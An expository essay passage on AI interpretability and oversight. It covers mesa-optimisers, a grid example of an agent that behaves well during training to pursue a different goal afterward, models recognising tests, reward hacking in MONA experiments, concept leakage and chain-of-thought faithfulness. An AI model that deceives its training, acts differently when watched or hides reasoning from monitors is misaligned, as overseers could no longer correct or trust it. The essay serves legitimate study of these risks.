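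Another model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowered the risk of death. The rule fit the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the treatment that had lowered their risk.

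The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, although nobody observed it there. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without the asthmatic patients. But they decided against using the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the network might have recommended sending them home. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but the association was a single weight that the researchers could change.

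Their caution seems to have been justified. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each characteristic, plus a few terms for pairs of characteristics. It scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and people could inspect each curve. The curves showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, possibly because these patients had received earlier or more aggressive care. In his 2017 talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana added heart disease to the list and said he believed the original network had learned these patterns too. The rule-based model had no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so it had not revealed them. A readable model can therefore reveal a problem in the data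 without revealing everything an opaque model learned from it.

In the formula, each dangerous recommendation would count as an attempt, and doctors would complete the attempt by following the recommendation. A system needs little competence of its own to cause harm if people act on its output. Opacity also prevented harm in this case, because the researchers refused to use a model they could not read. By refusing, they also gave up whatever good a more accurate model would have done.

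### Scoring well with the wrong aim

The pneumonia network learned a bad correlation but had no aims. With more capable systems, opacity could increase the number of attempts, because developers might be unable to tell a system with the aim they intended from one that merely scores well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of this problem.

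Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it does not search for anything. Training is an optimiser, since it searches for good parameters. It could produce a network that is also an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser. Programmers choose the objective used in training, but nobody chooses the objective inside the network, because training selects for behaviour that scores well, whatever objective produced it.

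Training on many different tasks may make such networks more likely. In a simplified model from the same work, training has a fixed amount of effort, P, to spend on N situations that each need a different response. It can tune the network's response to each one, or it can spend f(x) of the effort on building a general search that contributes x in every situation. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

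As an invented example, suppose P is 1,000, and building a search uses 100 of that and adds 10 in each situation. With 5 situations, tuning alone gives each one 200, and building the search gives each one 190. With 50 situations, the figures are 20 and 28. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable assumptions, but it suggests that the breadth that makes a system useful could also give it objectives that nobody specified.

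One of their examples is an agent that learns to find the door in a maze. If every door in training is red, an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things will get identical scores. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the second agent will skilfully go to the wrong place. Developers who thought of blue doors could test for this. But with a complicated objective, a great many wrong aims fit the training data, and developers would have to think of a situation that exposes each one.

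Tests may fail completely if the agent can work out how training operates. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent on a three-by-three grid. The programmers reward it for reaching corner A, but its learned objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It runs five times, the first two in training. If it goes to B during training, an update changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs and then to B in the three runs after training, it reaches B three times. The second strategy serves the agent's objective better and also gets a perfect training score. This kind of deception requires an objective that extends beyond the current run, some knowledge of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end.

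If developers could read the objective inside a network, they could reject a network with the wrong objective before anyone used it. Suppose ten networks score equally well and three have the wrong objective. A developer choosing by score alone has a 30% chance of picking a bad one. An inspection that finds two of the three, with no false alarms, reduces the chance to 12.5%. Hubinger and colleagues considered selecting networks in this way, but in 2019 they thought such methods were out of reach, mainly because transparency techniques were too limited. They also worried that the inspection would have to be better at finding problems than the network was at hiding them.

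The argument is largely conceptual. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers and that nobody knew whether later ones would. They were also unsure whether internal search was necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. Their most secure conclusion is the more modest one that systems with equal training scores may have different aims, because training grades only behaviour.

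### How competence changes what overseers catch

A more competent AI system is more likely to complete what it attempts, and it can also be harder to catch when it does something wrong. An overseer who could not have done a piece of work may also be unable to find its faults. But a computer can check a formal proof that no person could have written, and running a program will expose many of its bugs. Long-term plans and research strategies are much harder to check because their faults may take years to appear.

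More capable models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. They can learn to do more with the limited computation available between tokens, and measurements in frontier models suggest that unwritten reasoning is growing. When a reasoning step moves from the text into the activations, anyone monitoring the chain of thought loses that evidence.

A capable model may also recognise a test from small clues, such as an implausibly convenient password file. Rost notes that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to weights and training logs does not solve the problem. He compares six arrangements for governing AI, ordered by how far the system's capability exceeds the overseer's. They range from COMPAS, a proprietary sentencing tool that predicts reoffending about as well as untrained volunteers, to frontier models, where disclosure no longer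 restores oversight. Rost made all the ratings himself, and he points out that the most capable systems in his sample also had some of the weakest institutions overseeing them. His cases therefore cannot show that capability alone caused the difference.

Some effects of competence help overseers. A better system makes fewer honest mistakes, which reduces the number of attempts. Competent systems can also do some of the auditing. Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, far too many for people to label by hand, so they used an AI system to describe what the features meant. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, 30 million would be at most 3% of them, and further progress will probably depend on automated labelling. But the labels are only as trustworthy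 as the system that writes them. If the auditing system is closely related to the one it audits, both may have the same flaw.

The combined effect of competence on the chance of a miss is therefore hard to predict. That chance could fall if developers use new models to improve auditing as quickly as they use them for everything else. But the first effects described here come automatically with a better model, whereas someone has to build and pay for better auditing.

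### Opacity as a source of other risks

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that many of the risks of generative AI are consequences of opacity. Developers cannot reliably predict harmful behaviour if they do not understand the mechanisms that produce it. Opacity also makes it hard to find clear evidence of a danger, so people who find the theoretical arguments compelling and people who find them laughable cannot settle their disagreement. He explains misuse similarly. Developers can discover jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, only by trial and error. If they could see the model's internals, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

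Opacity makes the risks of an AI system harder to detect and correct, but competence determines how much damage the system can do. A completely readable model that could design a biological weapon would still be dangerous if someone stole its weights and removed its safeguards. Amodei partly recognises this when he describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, since there would be no race if opacity were the whole problem. He also writes that opacity keeps AI out of some high-stakes uses, because companies cannot put limits on its errors, and out of some mortgage decisions, because the law requires an explanation. Better interpretability could therefore lead companies to use AI more in the settings where a remaining flaw would do the most harm.

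In 2025 Amodei wrote that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in truly real-world conditions. By November 2026, *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) could list several incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems, including the attack on the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. A system's actions alone can therefore provide strong evidence of dangerous behaviour, but they do not necessarily reveal what it was aiming for, and this evidence arrives only after an attempt.

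Amodei's argument remains strong for systems that behave differently when tested. He notes that outward behaviour is unreliable evidence about deceit, because a deceitful system would try to behave well. He compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may be informative but isn't reliable. Inspecting a model's activations could reveal deceit that its behaviour conceals, and when Anthropic had teams search for a planted flaw, some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. But inspection is also a kind of test, and if developers repeatedly train a model until the inspection finds nothing, they may select for flaws it cannot detect. This is a version of Hubinger and colleagues' worry about models hiding their flaws. Amodei bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems, even in very advanced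 models. He was much less sure that it would arrive before the systems that needed it most.

### When testing is enough

Medicine provides a good argument for relying on things people do not understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Explanations can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials later showed that they were wrong. On this view, hospitals should test an AI system on a specific task against current practice, approve it only for that task, and keep checking it in use. If an opaque system proves more accurate, always choosing a simpler one will harm patients.

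The asthma case fits this view better than it first appears. The rule correctly predicted who would die under standard care. Using that prediction to decide who needed the care would have been a mistake, because the data could not show that. A test on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those asthmatics would also have gone to intensive care. A trial in which the network influenced admissions might have exposed it, but the researchers considered that too dangerous, and they needed a readable model to discover the danger.

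But neither a pill nor the pneumonia network could tell a trial from ordinary use. When a system can, passing tests is weaker evidence that it will behave well in ordinary use. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1%. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system recognises 99% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30 or so provide evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use, and the limit rises to 10%. If it recognises every test, even a million clean results are compatible with any failure rate in ordinary use. Testers would not usually know what share of the tests the system recognised, so they could not correct for it.

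Testing is still useful for such systems. Developers can make tests more realistic and collect evidence during ordinary use, where there is no test for the system to recognise. This works for failures that are frequent and mild enough to learn from. It is much less reassuring when a single failure could be catastrophic, or when a system could wait for a rare opportunity. In those cases, developers need to supplement test results with evidence about how the system works, or with limits on what it can do.

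### Opaque people

People are also opaque, and societies govern them anyway. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A loan officer may be swayed by an applicant's clothes and later sincerely explain the decision by citing income. Courts and agencies accept such reasons without asking for an account of the neurons behind them. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations from algorithms should be similarly practical, and that demanding to inspect the internals could keep better systems out of use.

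In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill opposes an argument with two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers. The second is that, if they are, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise does not follow from fairness alone. People might also be too opaque for some jobs, and a society may accept opaque judges because it has no alternative, but it can choose which machines to build. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard and specify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet the higher standard.

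Zerilli and colleagues have a strong case when it comes to an ordinary loan refusal. The applicant needs to know which facts counted and how to challenge them, and a complete record of activations would be useless. The comparison with people is weaker for systems that may behave differently when tested. People do this too, but employers know roughly what people want and how hard it is for them to keep up a pretence. They can also consult former colleagues and threaten punishments that people care about. None of this transfers reliably to a new AI system. A flaw in a widely used model can also appear in every copy at once, while a clerk's hidden prejudice affects only the cases that clerk handles.

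People who oversee AI systems can do things that employers can't do with employees, such as running the same case a thousand times with small changes or restoring an earlier version of the system. These abilities help only if overseers use them, so they are a reason to require more transparency from machines than from people.

Institutions also govern people without fully understanding them. A bank may require two signatures for a large payment because it cannot be sure what any one employee intends. Similarly, restricting an AI system's permissions lowers the chance of completion without making the system more readable. In the invented example, restrictions that cut the opaque system's completion rate from 80% to 5% would reduce the harm from 4 to 0.25, a larger reduction than full readability would achieve. But the same restrictions may prevent the useful work that justified building a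 capable system. The more freedom its owners give it, the more they depend on being able to tell what it is doing.

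## Experiments that compare supervising steps with supervising results

Researchers can test what supervising the steps achieves by training two systems on the same task, giving one targets for its intermediate steps and the other only the right answers. They have done this in image recognition and mathematics. Supervising the steps often lowered accuracy only slightly, if at all, and produced steps that people were more likely to judge correct. It did not guarantee that the answer depended only on what those steps appeared to represent, and with image models researchers could measure how much it depended on other information.

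### Networks that must name concepts first

A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of named concepts and then uses them to predict its answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built such models for two tasks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One model graded the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3 by first predicting ten features that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other identified 200 species of bird from photographs by first predicting 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The researchers converted an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept. Information from the image could then reach the answer only through those units.

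Call the part that turns an image x into concept scores g, and the part that turns the scores into an answer f. In independent training, g learns from the concept labels and f learns from the true concepts, so neither part adapts to the other. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores, including the mistaken ones. Joint training adjusts both parts together to minimise

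error of the answer f(g(x)) + λ × error of the concepts g(x)

The number λ sets how much the concept labels count in training. If it is zero, the labels have no effect and the result is an ordinary end-to-end network. As it grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

| Training | X-rays: root mean square error in grade | Birds: species identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 76.0% |
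| Sequential | 0.418 | 75.7% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 80.1% |
| End to end, no concept labels | 0.441 | 82.5% |

Using the concepts did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the end-to-end network. On the birds, using the concepts lowered accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points, with the smallest drop under joint training.

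People could correct a bottleneck model by changing the concepts it predicted. A radiologist who notices that it has missed a bone spur can change that one score and get a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with their true values, and correcting two of the ten reduced the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The concepts were harder to recover from a network trained end to end. When the researchers predicted bird attributes from a weighted sum of that network's activations, they got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models.

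One control was a joint X-ray model with λ set to only 0.01. Giving it the true concepts made its grades slightly worse, so its concept units evidently held something other than the concepts.

### What else the concept scores carried

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for this extra information by training X-ray models with one concept instead of ten. For comparison, they trained a predictor that received only the true value of that concept. Its error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 depending on the concept, and the independent and sequential models did about as badly. But the jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they achieved with all ten concepts. With the tenth concept, the joint model's error was 0.44, compared with 0.80 for the predictor that received the true value, so the joint model must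 have been passing other information through the concept's unit.

It could do so because a concept score is a number with many decimal places, and the label only roughly determines its value. Suppose a unit should output 1 whenever an X-ray shows a bone spur. If it outputs 0.93 for mild arthritis and 0.98 for severe arthritis, the concept error hardly changes, but f can learn to use the difference as a measure of severity. Joint training encourages this because it also adjusts the concept units to reduce the error in the final answer, as happened with the sensor module in the earlier driving example.

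Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed the effect on artificial data with three unrelated quantities. The right answer was "yes" if at least two of them were positive, but the model had concept units for only the first two. Knowing whether those two are positive settles the answer half the time. A network that received the true values of both concepts ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case with probability 0.875. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so the units named for the first two quantities had also carried nearly all the information it needed about the third. When the model had units for all three concepts, the units still mixed information about different concepts, though less severely.

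Sequential training did not fully prevent leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues had a model predict whether handwritten digits were odd or even from the concepts "is a four" and "is a five", and removed every four and five from the data. The correct label for both concepts was then always "no", so the labels could support only a guess, but the model was right 69% of the time. The score for "is a four" depends on how much an image resembles a four, so it carries some information about which other digit the image shows, even though nobody had trained the units to convey this.

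Sequential training therefore removes the incentive to leak but not the capacity. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) accordingly credits it with reducing leakage. Rounding every score to yes or no reduces leakage further. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding brought accuracy back down to chance on tasks where the concepts had nothing to do with the answer. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats models with separately trained, rounded concepts as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount about the images. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a leak. Each rounded score contains only its own prediction, but many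 of them together may identify an image in ways unrelated to the concepts they are named for.

An auditor should therefore be careful even when a layer has the right labels and predicts them accurately, because high concept accuracy shows that the layer contains the concept but not what else it contains. The one-concept test exaggerates the problem, since a model with a good set of concepts benefits less from leaking. But developers rarely know whether their set is complete, and joint training leaks most when it is incomplete.

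### Word problems and written steps

In a language model, the written steps of a solution take the place of the named concepts. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tested the distinction that Ought's essay had drawn. Their paper, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, was the first thorough comparison of supervising steps with supervising results. It used grade-school word problems and a model of 70 billion parameters.

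The outcome-based version started with five worked examples in its prompt. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it on those that reached the right answer, then repeated the cycle. The process-based version learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. In the test, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave the most common answer. For each version, human raters then checked the steps of 200 solutions that had correct final answers.

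The outcome-based version got 23.5% of the answers wrong and the process-based version 22.3%, so a test of answers alone would have rated them almost equal. But among solutions with the right answer, 19.8% of the outcome-based ones contained a wrong step, against 11.4% of the process-based ones. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. An outcome-trained solution gave the correct answer, 12, but one of its steps stated that there are two days in a day.

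The gap in reasoning errors is less certain than it appears from the averages, because raters often disagreed. When both raters had to find a mistake, the error rate was 7.9% for the outcome-based version and 4.8% for the process-based version. When one rater was enough, the rates were 31.7% and 18.0%. The training methods also differed, since the outcome-based version practised on its own attempts while the process-based version copied people. A cleaner comparison started with the process-based version and added outcome training. Wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while wrong steps rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, a change too small to be statistically significant.

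Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which are separate networks that score solutions. One learned only from whether the final answer was right. Its step-by-step scores agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time, probably because recognising a bad step was easier for it than working out the answer. When the researchers rewarded the outcome-based version with this model's scores instead of checking its answers directly, its rate of wrong steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. The reward model selected the final solution in both cases.

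Outcomes can therefore provide some information about steps, at least in mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. Uesato and colleagues expected a wider gap between supervising steps and supervising results in other subjects. For example, an assistant rewarded for satisfying users might manipulate them into giving better ratings, so a bad step would improve the outcome.

### Grading competition mathematics

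Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for step supervision on MATH, a set of much harder competition problems (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023). They supervised only the reward model and kept the model that wrote the solutions the same.

People labelled the steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, stopping at the first mistake in each solution, and produced 800,000 labels. The process-supervised reward model learned to predict these labels, and its score for a solution was the product of the probabilities that each step was right. For example, ten steps at 0.99 each give a score of 0.90, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.18. The outcome-supervised reward model learned only whether solutions had reached the right answer. Each reward model then picked the solution it scored highest from many solutions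 to the same problem.

The process-supervised model chose correctly on 78.2% of 500 test problems. The outcome-supervised model did much worse, only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the process-supervised model scored 72.9%, the outcome-supervised model 63.8%, and taking the most common answer 61.3%.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that removed this difference. They used the large process-supervised model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions. One set of models was trained with a label for every step, another with the large model's overall verdict on each solution, and a third with a check of the final answer. The models trained with step labels performed best at every amount of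 data. Those trained with the overall verdict also did better than those trained with the answer check, because the large model could reject solutions that reached the right answer by luck.

This is good evidence that step labels train a reward model to judge finished solutions better than result labels do. It does not show how a model's reasoning changes when it is trained with rewards from such a reward model, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately left that experiment out. Their scores are also dated. By 2025, a model trained mainly with rewards for correct answers could solve 97.3% of the same 500 problems without a reward model to choose among its attempts.

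### Why outcome rewards took over

That model was R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no human solutions to imitate. A program rewarded the model for getting the right answer and for putting its reasoning between the required markers, regardless of the content of that reasoning.

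For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, and training compared them with one another:

advantage = (attempt's reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If four of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training therefore also reinforces any mistaken steps in the successful attempts. On AIME, a difficult American school competition, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its solutions became much longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches.

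DeepSeek had tried process reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them. Individual steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Checking whether a step is right is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive to collect in large numbers. The model being trained also learns to exploit the reward model, so the developer has to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek saw the same problem with a reward model for helpfulness, whose scores rose while the model being trained got worse at programming. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for choosing among finished solutions, as Lightman and colleagues had done, and did not claim that they could never work in training.

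A program that checks answers costs little to run, is hard to exploit and can be used on large numbers of mathematics and code problems. These advantages matter more as training gets longer, and they would hold even if outcome rewards did not teach better reasoning. DeepSeek did suspect that human patterns of reasoning might limit a model, but it presented this as a hypothesis.

R1-Zero was trained without any target for its reasoning, and as a result its text was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek began with several thousand readable examples and added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. When DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, the language stayed consistent, whereas without the reward it became steadily more mixed as training went on. Mathematics scores were about the same with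 the reward and coding scores were slightly lower, but DeepSeek used it anyway because people preferred the resulting text.

The effect of readability on the full-sized model is harder to isolate because too much else changed between versions. An early version of R1 trained on the readable examples scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributed the lower score to the small number of examples. The finished R1 scored 79.8% and was far better than R1-Zero at competitive programming, but worse on graduate-level science questions.

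The language reward is also a weak form of process supervision. It counts words and ignores their meaning, so a misleading explanation in fluent English would earn the full reward. Mixed languages inconvenience readers but hide little from a bilingual one. The mixing does show that outcome training can make text less readable when nothing rewards readability. R1's training also put some direct pressure on the content of the reasoning, because its safety reward model graded the reasoning along with the answer. Its helpfulness reward model graded only the final summary.

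### Step-level rewards since R1

Research on step-level rewards has continued, increasingly with machine-generated labels. One popular technique has a model finish the solution many times from the same step. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75. This costs less than paying people to label steps, but the score depends entirely on outcomes. A false statement will score well if later steps usually correct it, and a sound step on a hard problem may score badly.

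Other projects use a stronger model to judge steps. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro labelled each step after being given the problem and the correct final answer. The researchers then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to predict those labels and used it to evaluate reasoning. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier for proofs in ordinary language. Formal checking has the firmest basis of these methods, because Lean accepts a step only if it follows, but it works only for arguments that can be translated into formal mathematics.

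DeepSeek's objections have persisted. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that process reward models usually failed on mathematics harder than the problems they had learned from, and did worse than language models asked to criticise each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a process reward model is still an opaque learned judge that a model in training can exploit. The paper promotes a rival method, in which programs check the steps, so it is not a neutral source. It also points out that when agents take actions such as editing files or searching the web, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, and researchers have to estimate this from the final outcome.

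Step-level rewards are therefore in active use for checking and ranking mathematical work, but are much less settled as a way to train general reasoning. Computing the labels from final answers, instead of having people supply them, also weakens the original case for these rewards. Uesato and colleagues hoped that process supervision would favour steps that people understand, because people had to understand a step to approve it.

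### Approval in place of long-run reward

Another approach supervises actions instead of lines of reasoning. *MONA* (2025), a proposal by Farquhar and colleagues, is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for an action includes everything good that follows from it, so an agent can learn a series of moves that pays off only at the end, even if no overseer understands it. MONA cuts this connection. Training optimises each step separately, for

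immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful beforehand.

In an invented example, an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns a reward if the program passes. Its programs pass 60% of the time when the tests are thorough and 100% of the time when they are trivial. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes the final reward back to the first step, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, an overseer reads the tests and scores them, perhaps 0.8 for thorough ones and 0.2 for trivial ones, and later success does not change that score. If the overseer could not tell them apart and gave both 0.5, training would still not push the agent towards trivial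 tests, so MONA can prevent a trick that nobody has detected.

The experiments included a two-step task of this kind and another in which a language model could hide information in its first step for use in its second. In a third setting, an agent moved boxes around a grid and could block the camera that was watching it. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned the multi-step tricks, and models trained with MONA did not. These were small environments built to contain a known trick, so they are stronger evidence that the mechanism works than of how much it would matter in a commercial system.

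MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. The agent could still write tests that look thorough but are not, or add a persuasive comment that wins undeserved approval. *MONA* accepts this tradeoff because single-step reward hacking is easier to deal with. The method can also make the agent less capable. An agent overseen by a weak chess player, for example, would lose approval for a brilliant sacrifice and might never learn to make one.

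Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, had made this point in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, a 2023 essay about an earlier, similar proposal. He agreed that such training addresses one real danger, in which overseers fail to notice manipulative behaviour, reward it, and so make it more common. But it does not rule out a system that behaves well until it gets a chance to misbehave. He also expected that the systems where safety matters most would lose a great deal of ability, possibly so much that they could do nothing significant.

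How far Byrnes is right depends a good deal on the size of a step. If one step is a complete response with thousands of words of reasoning, training like R1's could take place inside it, and the agent would lose relatively little. But the reasoning inside that step would have no more supervision than R1-Zero's. Shorter steps give the overseer more to judge and leave the agent less room to discover methods the overseer would not have thought of. Byrnes's objection is strongest for short steps and for tasks where progress depends on trying things that look unpromising.

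### Approved steps and the computation behind them

None of these experiments shows that the model used the steps people approved to produce its answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and their raters checked only whether the reasoning was correct.

Concept bottleneck models have an advantage here because all the information from the image has to pass through the concept units. Koh and colleagues considered adding a direct connection from the image to the answer to make up for missing concepts. They warned that people could then no longer change one concept cleanly, because the direct connection might carry information about it too. A language model has this kind of connection by default, since its final answer can draw on the original question and on activations from every earlier position, as well as on the words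 of its solution. A careful grader could therefore approve every line of a correct solution even though the model didn't use those lines to reach its answer. To find out whether the answer depends on a step, researchers have to change the step and see whether the answer changes, as Koh and colleagues did with concepts.

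## Experiments on whether written reasoning shows what a model computed

Editing a language model's written steps can show whether its answer depends on them, but the answer can also depend on things the model never wrote. Researchers look for such omissions by adding something to the question that changes the model's answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. More recently, they have measured how well a reader of the reasoning can predict what the model is doing, including for models that do part of their reasoning without words.

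### Editing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model by editing its written reasoning in several ways on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of the people in an imaginary country own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to find what share of the whole population has at least four. It multiplied the two figures and chose the right answer, 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning and let the model continue from there. It worked out 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The 24% in the question was unchanged, so the written step must have affected the answer.

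In another test, Lanham and colleagues cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. On algebra questions, the model's final answer differed from the one it gave without any reasoning more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it differed less than 10% of the time. They point out that reasoning that doesn't change the answer may still correctly describe how the model reached it, but there is less reason to expect it to.

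Written reasoning could also improve a model's answers in ways unrelated to its content. Writing more tokens gives the model more computation, which might help by itself. To test this, the researchers replaced the reasoning with rows of dots of various lengths, and accuracy did not improve. The wording might also encode information that human readers would not notice, so they had a language model paraphrase the reasoning, and accuracy hardly changed. Both results are reassuring about that model, whose reasoning averaged only four sentences, but they are weaker evidence about models that write thousands of words.

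Larger models tended to rely less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answer of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than that of the model with 175 billion. On addition problems, whose difficulty the researchers could control, reliance fell as the models got larger and as the sums got easier. Reasoning that one model needs to reach its answer may therefore have no effect on the answer of a more capable model.

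Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to find out how the model reached its answers. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes a partial substitute, using probes, which are small classifiers trained here to predict a model's eventual answer from its activations. In some cases the probes showed that the model was already strongly confident in an answer while it kept writing, although its text didn't show this. The extra text may still have been useful, because a model may check an answer it already favours, but a reader would have thought the question was more open than it was.

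### Adding a hint to the question

In a hint test, researchers ask the same question twice, once normally and once with a cue that favours a particular answer, such as the user saying, "I think the answer is B." If the model switches to B, the cue probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the cue. In an early experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023), summarised by Lanham and colleagues, the cue was a bias in the worked examples given to the model. The model's answers followed the bias, but its reasoning gave a different explanation.

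Only answers that change because of the hint count towards the result. If a hint changes 200 answers out of 1,000, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 78 of those 200 cases, the model has acknowledged the hint 39% of the time. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported that rate for DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), which repeated the test and got 74.8%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) had found 59%.

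*Lie to Me* gives three likely reasons why its figure differs from Anthropic's. It used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledging a hint, and R1 may have changed between the two studies. The rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model, so comparisons within one study are more informative. In Chua and Evans's study, a DeepSeek model without R1's training in reasoning described the cue only 7% of the time, compared with 59% for R1. They also found some evidence that training with reward models makes explanations less faithful, which may help to explain the difference. But even by the highest of the three figures, R1 failed to mention the hint in about a quarter of the cases where the hint had changed its answer.

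A model may also give different answers when asked the same question twice, so some of the answers that match a hint would have matched it anyway. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, use a score that allows for this. If a model reaches the hinted answer a share a of the time with the hint and b without it, the hint must account for at least

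(a − b) ÷ a

of the successes. With a = 80% and b = 20%, that is 75%. If a monitor attributes 60% of the successes to the hint, it scores 0.6 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8. The score has a maximum of 1 and does not count false alarms, so a monitor that blamed the hint every time would look perfect.

Reasoning that omits a hint is incomplete, but the omission does not show that the model meant to hide anything. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that researchers often infer too much from this one test when they call reasoning unfaithful. A chain of thought is a compressed report that can contain much of the reasoning behind the answer without mentioning the hint. The hint can affect the answer directly through the activations, and ordinary training does not require a model to list everything that influenced it. To show intent, researchers would need further evidence, for instance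 that the model represented the hint's influence internally and left it out because of who might read the text. The test can also err in the other direction, because a model may mention a hint that it did not need. For an overseer, though, an innocent omission can do as much harm as a deliberate one. A doctor who reads a model's reasoning about a diagnosis needs to know whether the model was just agreeing with the referral letter.

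### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

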